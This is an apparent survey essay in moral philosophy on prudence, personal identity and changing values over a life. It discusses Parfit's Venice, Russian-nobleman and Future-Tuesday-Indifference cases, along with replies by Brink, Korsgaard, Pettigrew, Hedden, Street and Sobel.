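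He suspects that the mistake is equating change with the loss of connections. Someone who rethinks her abilities and responsibilities and then changes career is acting on her earlier reflections, so the change itself connects her earlier and later selves. This is a good point about chosen changes, and it suggests that connectedness falls more slowly over most lives than Parfit supposed. It doesn't cover forgetting or ambitions that fade.

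Brink also argues that reductionists should care about continuity alone. Identity is transitive, so if Ruth at thirty is the same person as Ruth at fifty, and Ruth at fifty is the same person as Ruth at seventy, then Ruth at thirty is the same person as Ruth at seventy. Continuity is transitive too, but connectedness is not, so identity can consist only in continuity. Parfit can agree about identity without accepting Brink's conclusion, since his division case was meant to show that identity isn't what matters, and his example of the lost memories was meant to show that connectedness does matter.

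Brink's main reply is that Parfit asks the wrong question. Parfit asks how one part of a life should regard another, such as how Ruth this afternoon should regard Ruth at seventy. Brink has argued that the person who acts, and who is compensated for her sacrifices, is the whole Ruth, and that all the parts of her life are equally parts of her, however weakly they are linked to each other. He uses the example of the relatives against Parfit. A man may leave his own money to his children rather than his cousins, but if the money belongs to the whole extended family, every member has an equal claim to it, regardless of how closely they are related.

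The two analogies illustrate the disagreement but don't settle it. Parfit insists that a person can only be concerned about something at a particular time, so the only question is how much Ruth should care now. Brink replies, in effect, that Ruth now is like a trustee who must not favour her own branch of the family. We can't tell which of them is right without already knowing whether her later interests have as strong a claim on her as her present ones.

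### Korsgaard on what an agent has to identify with

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) grants for the sake of argument that there is no deep sense in which she will be the subject of the experiences her body has later. She thinks practical reasons still require her to regard herself as the same agent.

Korsgaard begins with the question of what makes someone one person even at a single moment. One man whose surgeons had cut the nerves between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy reached out to hug his wife with one arm and tried to shove her away with the other. If the halves of your brain conflict, you still have to settle on one course of action, because you have only one body. When you deliberate, you also think of yourself as something separate from your desires that chooses between them. Neither kind of unity requires a soul or a further fact.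 Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state rather than a nation. A nation is a matter of shared history, but citizens make themselves into a state by adopting a way of making decisions together.

Korsgaard argues that the same necessity extends over time. Friendships, careers and even healthy habits take years, and someone who pursues them has to think of herself as the person who will carry them on. As Korsgaard puts it, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Asking why Ruth's present self should cooperate with her later ones wrongly assumes that the present self already has its own separate reasons. To have reasons at all, Ruth must identify with something, such as being a doctor or a good friend, and that usually involves identifying with her future self too. Korsgaard concludes that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content.

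On this account, some links count for more than others. A belief you have thought through and endorsed is more your own than one you have held since childhood and never examined. A person who makes herself braver remains herself, however much she changes, but she may not if a surgeon changes her without her consent.

Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, defends Parfit. Anomaly argues that projects and friendships take time, but a rewarding project may take only a few weeks and a friendship a few years. People need some future to act in, but it doesn't follow that they need to identify with all of it. Later selves also can't bargain with the present self, since they can do nothing for her in return once she is gone. Korsgaard had also complained that Parfit moves from facts about identity to claims about reasons without justification. Anomaly answers that Parfit begins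 with the reason to promote one's own good, which everyone in the dispute accepts, and asks only how far it extends.

Korsgaard seems to have shown that concern for one's future does not depend on a theory of persons. If Ruth is training as a doctor, she already has to treat next year's examinations as hers, whatever philosophers conclude about brain transplants. This is enough to answer the Extreme Claim for anyone who has long-term plans, but it does not establish equal concern for all parts of one's future. Ruth can identify with the doctor she will be in two years and still care little about that doctor's teeth, as long as a sore jaw won't keep her from qualifying. The boy who smokes may have no plans beyond the age of thirty, in which case the argument does not apply to his life after that.

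### Feeling connected, and saving money

Psychologists have since tested whether people care less about a future self to whom they feel less connected. Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, had graduating students read that leaving college would or would not change the core of who they were. Those who read that it would were less willing to wait for a more valuable gift certificate. Hershfield and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, used virtual reality to show some participants an aged version of themselves and others their present appearance. Participants then divided an imaginary $1,000 between several uses. Those who had seen their older selves put an average of $172 into a retirement fund, compared with $80 for the others. This is weak evidence about long-term saving, because the money was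 imaginary and participants allocated it only minutes after a striking experience.

Both results fit Parfit's account of how people think, but a defender of equal concern could also have predicted them. Ramsey blamed discounting on a weak imagination, which seeing one's own aged face in a mirror might strengthen. If he was right, the aged face corrected a mistake that the participants who saw their present faces were still making, whereas on Parfit's view those participants need not have been mistaken, and the aged face merely changed how people felt. The sums of money would be the same in either case, so they can't show which view is right. The experiments also measured or altered how connected people felt to their future selves, whereas Parfit's argument concerns how many memories, aims and traits will actually last. A student who has just read that graduation will transform her may feel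 disconnected from the person she will be next year, even if she then changes very little.

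## When a person's values change, 1984 to the present

Ruth dislikes the pain of a toothache today and will dislike it in two years, so everyone can agree about what will be good for her later, even if they disagree about whether that gives her a reason to act now. Many other things people care about are less stable. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts so as to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. But his idea of what is good may change so much that he can satisfy the desires of one period only by frustrating those of another. Equal concern for all the parts of his life then seems to require him to work for things he thinks worthless.

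### Fifty years of saving Venice

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that he has spent fifty years trying to save Venice and making regular payments to a Venice Preservation Fund. All that time, his two strongest desires were that Venice survive and that he help save it. Then a new passion takes hold of him and he stops caring about the city. The case raises the question of whether he still has a reason to pay into the fund.

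We can ignore many past desires because they were conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the person wanted something only if she would still want it when the time came. Ruth may want to swim when the moon rises tonight, but probably only if she still feels like it then. If she doesn't, she loses nothing by staying indoors. Parfit thinks many desires are conditional in this way because we want the thing for the satisfaction it will bring, and it would bring none once the desire had gone.

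Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. The clearest examples are desires about what will happen after one's death, which people have without expecting to be alive to hold them. The desires about Venice were also unconditional. If someone had asked Parfit during those fifty years whether he wanted the city saved even if he later lost interest, he would have said yes.

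This is a problem for a self-interest theorist who thinks that a person's good consists in getting what he wants over his whole life. If timing makes no difference, past desires count as much as present and future ones. Suppose we multiply the strength of each desire by the number of years it lasts. The desire to save Venice had a strength of 10 for fifty years, for a total of 500. The new passion has a strength of 20, but Parfit has only five years to live, for a total of 100. By this measure it would be worse for him to stop paying, so the self-interest theory implies that he would be irrational to stop, although he doesn't want to go on and never will again.

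A self-interest theorist who says that past desires don't count admits that it can matter when a person has a desire. If people may ignore what they used to want because they don't want it now, a present-aim theorist will ask why they can't also ignore what they will want later.

Parfit considers the reply that a person may ignore a past desire if she lost it by changing her mind about what is worth wanting. But people lose many desires without changing their minds in this way. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost this desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. If unconditional past desires count equally, he has a strong reason to write poems now, though he has no desire to. He expects most of us to find this hard to believe.

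The self-interest theorist has better replies than this suggests. He can give up the desire theory for hedonism and say that the unwritten poems do Parfit no harm if Parfit doesn't miss them. Parfit accepts this, and his later arguments about pain don't depend on the desire theory.

Alternatively, the theorist can say that getting something is good for a person only if she wants it when she gets it. Saving Venice after Parfit has lost interest would then do him no good, but relief from the abscess will do Ruth good because she will want it when it comes. This rule gives the present no special status, because it applies in the same way whatever today's date is. A drawback is that if the composer dies the night before her opera opens, the performance does nothing for her, however much she had wanted it. A theorist who can accept this has an answer to the Venice case.

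### Values one expects to reject

This reply doesn't help with future values, because the person will want the things when she gets them. Nagel described such a case in 1970. Someone now values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He may be so convinced that his later values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Or he may treat both sets of values as preferences, under the higher principle "Live in the life-style of your choice", which would give him a reason to keep a respectable middle age possible. Nagel doubted that prudence applies to someone who gives his later values no weight. Timeless reasons require a person to promote whatever there will be reason to promote, but if his later values are mistaken, the fact that he will hold them may not show that there will be any reason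 to promote what he then wants.

Parfit turned the example into an argument against the self-interest theory. If a person's good consists in getting what he wants, the theory requires the young man to give his predicted values the same weight as his present ones, apart from a discount for the chance that he won't change. So he must not sign petitions that might seriously embarrass his conservative older self, unless an impartial calculation favours signing. Parfit thinks that nobody who regards his values as more than preferences can accept this. He compares values with beliefs. I can honestly say that something is true although I once didn't believe it or may stop believing it, but not that it is true although I don't believe it now. Similarly, a person who tries to act on the right values can only act on the ones he now thinks right.

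One objection is that people grow wiser. Parfit answers that if I can predict a particular change of mind, and I think it will be an improvement, I have in effect already changed my mind. People also get worse, and he remarks that many poets make worse choices in each successive edition of their selected poems. A sceptic might still ask why the young man's values are more likely to be right at twenty than at forty. But the sceptic should also ask why his values at twenty are more likely to be right than other people's. That leads to giving weight to the values of everyone who is equally likely to be right, rather than to special concern for one's own later opinions.

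This seems right as an argument about values, but it is less clear that it counts against prudence. If the young man will want tranquillity at forty, he may be miserable without it, and his misery will be bad for him whatever he thinks of tranquillity today. A mother who despises her son's taste in music can still buy him a concert ticket. Similarly, the young man can despise the values he will have at forty and still have a reason to make that part of his life go well. The self-interest theorist need only ask for equal concern about how well each part of the life goes, provided he doesn't define "going well" simply as getting what one wants.

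Parfit's most vivid case is about a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

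We normally think that someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order, but then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. But Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly feel that her husband can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man she married, who is no longer there. Parfit uses "earlier and later selves" to mean stages of one life that are only weakly connected psychologically.

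Prudence seems to require the young Russian to keep some land for the man he will become. Most readers probably side with his younger self, but this may be because giving land to peasants is generous. Suppose instead that a young landowner despises his peasants, expects to grow kinder, and makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away. Far fewer people would want her to keep that promise. If so, our reactions depend more on which values are better than on which come first.

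### Aneri's choice of career

Philosophers have since made several proposals about how to choose when one's values will change. We can compare them by using an example from Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Aneri has offers of a place on a police training programme and a job as a conservation officer. She thinks police work leaves very little room for self-direction, which she values almost as much as conformity, while the conservation job would give her some. But people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and enjoy the work. Pettigrew measures how much she values each career at three times in her life. With the figures he uses for illustration, they are as follows:

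| Career | In the past | Now | Later, if she chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink observes that discussions of such cases often treat a person's future values as fixed, when they depend partly on what she does now. Whether a radical young socialist becomes a complacent bourgeois, for example, probably depends on what he does. If his present ideals are worthwhile, he can often preserve them through his choices, and so avoid the conflict without favouring one part of his life over another. Aneri can do this by choosing conservation.

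When a person's present and later ideals unavoidably conflict, Brink thinks that what she should do depends on their merits. If the present ones are worthless and the later ones valuable, her objective reasons favour the later ones, even if she can't yet see this. If both are worthless, she should look for a third. If both are valuable, she should try to leave room for both. A young athlete, for example, may have to limit her training to avoid ruining her health or losing all chance of another profession. When no good compromise is possible, neutrality permits either modest success in both or full commitment to one, provided she chooses it by a method that gives both an equal chance, such as tossing a coin.

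Some people will find it inauthentic to hold back from acting on one's present ideals for the sake of ideals one doesn't yet have. Brink replies that a person lasts through time, so to be true to herself she must be true to all her reasonable ideals, including later ones. This is a reasonable account of what it might mean to be true to one's whole life, but it won't persuade someone who thinks authenticity means acting on what she now sincerely believes. She can hold that view and still accept that she will exist in twenty years.

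Brink's view fits our different reactions to the two landowners, but only because he assumes that some ideals are better than others. Someone who thinks a person's good depends entirely on that person's desires can't distinguish the two cases in this way. Brink's view also gives Aneri less guidance than it first seems to. She would give up some of her present ideals by joining the police, but her values would soon change to fit her work. If both careers are worthwhile, she can't work out which life would be better just by being neutral between the parts of her life.

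The philosopher Donald Bruckner models prudence on a social contract. He asks what the different stages of a person's life would agree to if each had a representative speaking for its desires. The model suits Nagel's young man, who expects to want security in twenty years whatever he does. His representatives might agree that he can take risks at twenty as long as he doesn't make a secure life at forty impossible. The model is harder to apply to Aneri, because the later stage that loves police work will exist only if she joins the police. We would first have to decide whether that stage gets a representative, whose vote could decide the outcome.

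In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a person who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married, so whatever she does, she will fail to satisfy her later preference. Pettigrew gives the similar case of a woman thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Bykvist concludes that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she prudentially ought to do.

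*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* draws the same lesson from a possible incoherence. Suppose a person's preferences settle which of two lives is better for her, while her desires settle whether each life is good for her. Aneri would love a career in the police but would like conservation even more. She would hate a career in conservation but would think the police still worse. Conservation would then be better for her, because she would prefer it whichever career she chose. But she would love the police career and hate the conservation one, so a life that was bad for her would be better for her than a life that was good for her. We can avoid this if we count only how she would feel about each life while she was leading it.

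With the figures in the table, this test favours the police, as long as the early period of frustration is short. It also gives the intuitively right answer about the marriage, since she should choose the life she would like more while living it. But it makes it too easy to improve a life by changing the person's mind. Pettigrew compares Aneri to someone who can either reduce oppression or learn to make peace with it. If that person would be equally content either way, the test gives her no prudential reason to prefer reducing oppression. Many people would say that her present hatred of oppression should count for something, even if she could get rid of it.

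**Pettigrew.** Pettigrew gives some weight to a person's values at every time. He treats her past, present and future selves as members of a group and takes a weighted average of their utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each self values an outcome:

V(a) = Σ P(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here V(a) is the value of choosing option a, P(s) is the probability that she now gives to state s if she chooses a, and we add up the results for all the possible states. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of her different selves in state s, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. She averages only the utilities, and relies on her present beliefs for the probabilities. Her earlier and later selves could complain if she considered only her present values, but not if she goes by her best evidence, since all her selves want to know the truth.

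If Aneri is certain how each career will turn out, conservation is worth 6 whatever the weights are. If she gives each of the three times a weight of one third, the police career is worth (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, so she should join. If she gives the past and the present 0.4 each and the future 0.2, the police career is worth 0.8 + 0.8 + 3.6, or 5.2, so she should choose conservation. The two careers are equal when the future has a weight of one quarter. If she would come to like police work only slightly more than conservation, say at 7 rather than 18, she should join only if the future has a weight of more than four fifths.

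Like Bykvist, Pettigrew ignores what the police officer would think of conservation. He also shows why "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad argument. Suppose a reader is choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, and knows he will get absorbed in either one and be glad he read it. If he strongly prefers the romance today, he should read it, even though he would also be glad to have read the thriller.

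Much depends on what determines the weights. Pettigrew suggests that a person might give some weight to past selves because their efforts have benefited her. That would give Parfit a small reason to go on thinking about Venice if he had gained something from those fifty years. She might give less weight to selves with whom she shares fewer memories and beliefs. Pettigrew also suggests, based on the case of the young Russian, that she should give more weight to selves whose values are closer to her present ones.

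Pettigrew considers the case of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will want the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, however strongly he will later object. The more strongly the older Fernando objects, the further his values are from the younger man's, and the less weight they get. But this argument works only if the weight falls fast enough to offset the stronger objection. If the objection doubles in strength and the weight given to his values falls by a quarter, his objection counts one and a half times as much as before.

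A defender of equal concern will also object that the older Fernando, who has to live on the pension, loses influence because he disagrees with the man who is deciding for him. That may be acceptable for a gift to charity, but it would be harder to accept if Fernando at thirty despised comfort and wanted to give away everything he would need at eighty.

These sums also assume that we can measure the utilities of different selves on one scale. The rise from 2 to 18 in how much Aneri values police work must be four times as large as today's gap between 2 and 6, not just a sign that she will use stronger words. Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers doubt that we can make such comparisons even within one life. If we can't, the formula gives no answer.

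Parfit had suggested that we should treat great imprudence as a moral wrong. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) develops a moral theory of prudence and asks what it requires of people towards their present and future selves. If we have duties to our future selves, Fernando's case differs importantly from Aneri's. There will be an older Fernando whether or not he signs, and if he signs, that man could say that his younger self had treated him unfairly. Aneri will probably be content later with whichever career she chooses, so it is hard to see which future self she could have wronged. But even in Fernando's case, a duty to look after his future self doesn't settle whether he should give that self what it will want or what he now thinks is good for it. Parents face the same question about their children.

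### Rationality at a single moment

All these proposals assume that what a person is like at other times has a special bearing on what it is rational for her to do today. Hedden rejects this assumption in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), where he defends time-slice rationality. He holds that, as far as rationality is concerned, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is no different in kind from the relation between two people. Lenman quotes the view's two central claims in *Reasons without Humans*. The first is that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that they concern only how a person's attitudes should be at one time. The second is that a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

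On this view Aneri should choose conservation if that is what she now prefers, all things considered. She may take account of her later enjoyment of police work if she now cares about it, but she isn't obliged to just because the enjoyment would be her own. If she expects to abandon the police training halfway through, she should treat this like news that a business partner was going to drop out, which may be a good reason not to start. But having once made a plan won't make it irrational for her to give it up later.

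Ruth will desperately want relief in two years, but on this view that future wish has no more claim on her today than Sam's would, unless she already cares more about it. Parfit thought self-interest theorists couldn't justify treating persons and times differently. Hedden avoids that problem, but only by giving up the idea that a rational person must be specially responsive to what she herself will later want.

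Students who keep changing their minds are a difficult case for Hedden. A reviewer of his *Reasons without Persons* calls one such student Capricious Carrie. She wants a degree, but she wants to study medicine one day, journalism the next and then biology, and she never completes the requirements for any of them. According to the reviewer, Hedden thinks he can explain her irrationality by her attitudes at a single moment, because her unsettled desires about what to study don't fit her desire for a degree. The reviewer objects that they do fit, since on Tuesday Carrie definitely wants to study philosophy, which is a perfectly good way to get a degree. Her attitudes are coherent each day, and the problem appears only over the whole term. The reviewer suggests that Hedden should accept this and call Carrie merely indecisive, not irrational.

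Hedden could say something stronger if Carrie knows that she keeps changing her mind. On Tuesday she then has good evidence that she will drop philosophy by Thursday, and so that enrolling in it won't get her a degree. If she still wants one, she ought to look that day for a way to commit herself, perhaps by paying a nonrefundable fee. Strotz recommended this kind of commitment to people who reverse their plans. The argument explains what is wrong with Carrie if she ignores her own record, but not if she sincerely and reasonably believes each morning that she has finally made up her mind.

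*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) raises a related objection. People usually adopt plans with details missing, and rationality seems to require them to fill in those details in time. Suppose Aneri decides to become a conservation officer but hasn't worked out how she will move house or when she will start. She can reasonably leave this open today, or tomorrow. But if she never settles these details, she will lose the job, even though there may be no single day on which her attitudes conflicted. The article concludes that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule that applies over time, requiring people to fill in their partial plans, though it also explores how someone might do without one.

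Even if we accept such a rule, it requires much less than prudence does. Aneri can satisfy it by working out the details of her plan or by dropping the plan for a better one. The rule would not require Ruth to have her tooth filled, because she never planned to avoid the abscess.

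## Can a pattern of concern be irrational in itself? Future Tuesdays, 1984 to the present

Ruth can go home without the filling and still be coherent. She hasn't reversed a plan, and she believes nothing false about the abscess. Anyone who still calls her irrational has to fault her pattern of concern itself, because she minds pain today but not pain in two years. Hume's followers deny that a pattern of concern can be irrational in itself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit tried to refute them by describing a man whose pattern of concern is so strange that hardly anyone would defend it.

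### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit describes a hedonist who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about all of them, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would. But if he is offered a very painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one next Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. Parfit calls this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

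The man has no false beliefs that would explain his choice. He knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a conventional calendar division. He can defend choosing the agony only by saying that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is no reason, and he writes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

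In 2001 Parfit restated the verdict in terms of reasons. The man has a strong reason not to prefer an ordeal that will be much more painful, and the fact that it will fall on a Tuesday gives him no reason to prefer it. Parfit added that "irrational", like "wicked", is a word for one extreme, and that a preference less clearly contrary to reason may deserve a milder word.

Parfit thought a desire could be odd without being irrational. Nagel had imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and who tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit thought this an excellent whim. The Tuesday man's preference is worse than odd, because he is choosing something well worth avoiding.

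If all reasons come from present desires, the man has most reason to choose the agony, since he knows the facts, is thinking clearly and prefers the Tuesday operation. Rejecting this conclusion means accepting that some concerns can be criticised in themselves, as the critical version of the present-aim theory allows. If we accept the conclusion, we can criticise Ruth only for incoherence, and she may not be incoherent.

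The Tuesday man could be called incoherent too, at least over time. On Monday he is content with his choice, but once the operation begins he will want to stop it and have the milder one on Wednesday. Parfit's criticism doesn't depend on this reversal, because he thinks the man's preference is already irrational on Monday.

### A line at a year and a line at a mile

Parfit expected some readers to object that we can't usefully discuss a preference so bizarre that nobody has it. He therefore described two other imaginary people whose attitudes are closer to common ones.

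Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that. Suppose this man must choose between two weeks of pain in eleven months' time and three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time. He chooses the three weeks, because they count for only one and a half. Parfit thinks it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away, but he finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it will come in 53 weeks rather than 52.

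The other man cares greatly about people who live less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a fire or flood within the mile but won't help the victims of a flood a mile and a quarter away. He really does care less about them, and isn't just following a policy to limit his giving. Parfit says that someone who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational, and few people think it irrational to care more about one's own community. But Parfit thinks it is irrational to care so differently about two suffering strangers because one is just inside the mile and the other just outside it.

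Parfit says that in all three cases the concern depends on a property that is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line". A positional property concerns only when or where something happens, not what it is like. The line is arbitrary because nothing important changes when Monday becomes Tuesday or when a distance passes one mile.

These two complaints are separate, and it isn't clear how much the line matters. Suppose the first man's concern instead falls gradually from full to half between the eleventh month and the thirteenth. He no longer draws a line, but he still counts the three weeks as one and a half and still chooses the longer ordeal. If his choice was irrational before, it is hard to see how this change could make it rational. If the change does excuse him, it may also excuse Ruth, provided her concern fades gradually with distance.

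A reader's comment under *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) describes someone who could reasonably draw an arbitrary line. He has several unpleasant things to get through every week, and he puts them all on Tuesdays just to keep the other six days free. He could just as well have picked Thursdays. Unlike Parfit's man, who doesn't care how painful his future Tuesdays will be, he would still prefer a less painful Tuesday to a more painful one.

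Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses Parfit's man to defend the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Someone indifferent to future Tuesdays could be very good at all of these and still lack a sensitivity to reasons that full rationality might require. Bostrom therefore takes no stand on whether the man is irrational.

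### Treating like cases alike

A follower of Hume might hope to explain what is wrong with the Tuesday man without saying that any desire is irrational in itself. *Examples of Irrational Desires* suggests one way to do this. The man fails to treat like cases alike, and his desires would be more coherent if he cared about Tuesdays as he does about other days. Michael Smith argued along these lines. He bases reasons on the desires a person would have after ideal deliberation, and if such deliberation makes desires more coherent and unified, it will remove the exception for Tuesdays.

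Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011) quotes Parfit's answer from a draft of *On What Matters*. Most of us also distinguish between pains, preferring milder ones to worse ones. To call the Tuesday man's distinction arbitrary and ours reasonable, we have to claim that we have reason to mind a pain less if it is milder, but not if it falls on a Tuesday. Both claims are about which features of a pain give us reasons to care about it, and Parfit thinks that someone who derives all reasons from desires isn't entitled to make them.

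Another comment under *Examples of Irrational Desires* raises a similar difficulty from a sceptic's point of view. If it is more coherent to care about seven days than about six, it should be more coherent still to care about everybody's happiness and not only one's own. By the same reasoning, one should then care about every organism, and about every emotion and not just happiness. The simplest pattern would be to rank every outcome equally, and so to prefer nothing. The blog's author replies that it isn't objectionably arbitrary to prefer happiness to misery, and that everything depends on which distinctions really matter. The reply is sensible, but it implies that coherence alone can't determine which distinctions to keep.

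Chappell points out that the Tuesday man could also become consistent by ceasing to care about agony on any future day. He would then treat like cases alike, but his attitude would be even further from the one he ought to have. If that is right, the demand for coherence doesn't explain what was wrong with him.

### Whether the Tuesday man would suffer

Sharon Street, who holds that a person's reasons depend on their own values, defended the man in her paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story.

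On the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges for agony on Tuesday to spare himself some lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if someone else takes over his body once a week. Our discomfort may then be partly moral, because the man on Monday seems to be mistreating the man on Tuesday.

On the second reading, the man is just as indifferent to pain during Tuesdays as before and after them. He stays calm while the surgeon cuts, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. In a sense, he feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it. Street argues that once we imagine this person in detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

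Parfit could accept much of this. In the draft that Sobel quotes, Parfit distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to be having a sensation one dislikes. He holds that pain is bad only because we dislike it. If the calm man doesn't dislike what he feels on Tuesdays, nothing bad happens to him in the operation, and choosing Tuesday is as sensible as having an injection in a numb arm. If he does dislike it, and is calm only in that he doesn't want it to stop, Parfit would still say he is in a bad state and has reason to avoid it.

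*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* makes a related reply. If the calm man were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore depend on how pain feels to him and not on the date. To separate the two, the post imagines a machine that can produce any experience, and offers him a choice:

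- On Tuesday the machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering. It will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment doesn't protect him.
- On Wednesday the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and has only been lucky not to suffer then. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

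This is a good answer to the second version of the story but not to the first, which is closer to what Parfit wrote. Street can still say of the first version that we are confusing imprudence with mistreatment.

A critic might answer that a man who books a painful operation for himself when a milder one is available mistreats nobody else but is still a fool. Neither version helps Ruth much. She won't be calm about the abscess when it comes, and most people thought her foolish before anyone suggested that she was wronging her later self.

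### The man who does not care about future agony

In his main case in *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit imagines knowing that some event will cause him a period of agony. The day on which it falls is irrelevant. Even after deliberating as well as anyone could, he has no desire to avoid the agony. A theory based only on present desires therefore implies, wrongly in Parfit's view, that he has no reason to avoid it.

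Sobel notes that Parfit calls only this one of his three arguments against such theories decisive. Critics had more often objected that people have reasons to be moral even if they don't care about morality. Many philosophers who base reasons on desires are willing to deny that, but it is much harder to deny that everyone has a reason to avoid agony.

Parfit thinks the case is possible even though a state isn't agony unless the person strongly wants it to end. He says this condition applies to agony while it lasts, so the man will want it to stop when it comes but may have no such desire today. Ruth has the same attitude to a smaller pain. An appeal to coherence works no better against him than against her, because he treats all future days alike.

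Parfit also denied that reasons begin with desires. In 2001 he discussed a passage in which Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Hume concludes that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit replies that Hume should have written "desired", since on Hume's theory nothing about pain gives us a reason to want to avoid it. Parfit thinks the reason to exercise gets its force from the reason at the end of the chain, and that a chain ending in a desire we have no reason to have gives us no reason to do anything. Chappell compares such a theory to an irrigation system with no water in it.

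A desire theorist can reply that Parfit's own chains of reasons end in much the same way. Parfit agrees that we have no reason to dislike the sensations we dislike, but holds that disliking them gives us reasons. Sobel argues that these likes and dislikes may well be a kind of desire. Even if they aren't, they are attitudes for and against things, which is what people who base reasons on desires have usually had in mind. So the fact that we have no reason to have an attitude can't be a general objection to treating it as a source of reasons, and Parfit needs to rely on the case of agony itself.

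Sobel answers that case with the rule that a person's later reasons already give her reason to help herself now. Parfit thought that a theory based on present desires couldn't include this rule. Sobel compares it to the rule that we should take the means to our ends, which desire theorists apply to everyone, including people who don't care about following it. Neither rule tells anyone what to want in the first place. If Parfit still insists that a theory with this rule isn't really subjectivist, Sobel would give up the name and keep the theory. This seems reasonable, but Sobel saves the desire theory by agreeing with Parfit that the man has a reason to avoid his agony. His rule also gives Ruth a reason to have the filling.

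### Garfield's Mondays

Parfit's Tuesday man treats some days of the week differently from others, and also treats the future differently from the present and the past. Podgorski separates the two by describing Garfield, who strongly prefers not to have pain on Mondays, although it feels the same to him on any day. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. His attitude covers the past as well. If he learns that he was badly hurt in a childhood accident he no longer remembers, he is glad that it wasn't on a Monday. Because his attitude to Mondays is the same before, during and after them, he has no cause to reverse his plans when Monday comes.

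We can state the argument against him in four steps:

1. At any given time, a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences.
2. It is an arbitrary difference between two pains that one falls on a Monday and the other doesn't.
3. Garfield's preferences depend on this difference.
4. So Garfield is irrational.

Podgorski, borrowing from the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, calls a difference arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to the other. Objecting that a pain's date is arbitrary in this sense is better than objecting that the date isn't part of the pain itself. Whose pain it is isn't part of the pain either, and few people think it irrational to care more about a pain because one's own child has it. The first step also doesn't imply that people who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla are irrational, since they usually have a reason, which is that they like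 the taste more.

A Humean rejects the first step, because if there are no reasons for preferences, having a preference without a reason can't be a fault. Sullivan regards the step as an elementary requirement of consistency, which even a Humean might have to accept, but Podgorski thinks this is a mistake. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if his preferences were circular. The first step requires preferences to be justified, not just consistent. One can also reject it without fully accepting Hume's view. Podgorski cites Lowry and Peterson, who allow that there are reasons for some desires but think it permissible to have others on grounds that count neither for nor against them.

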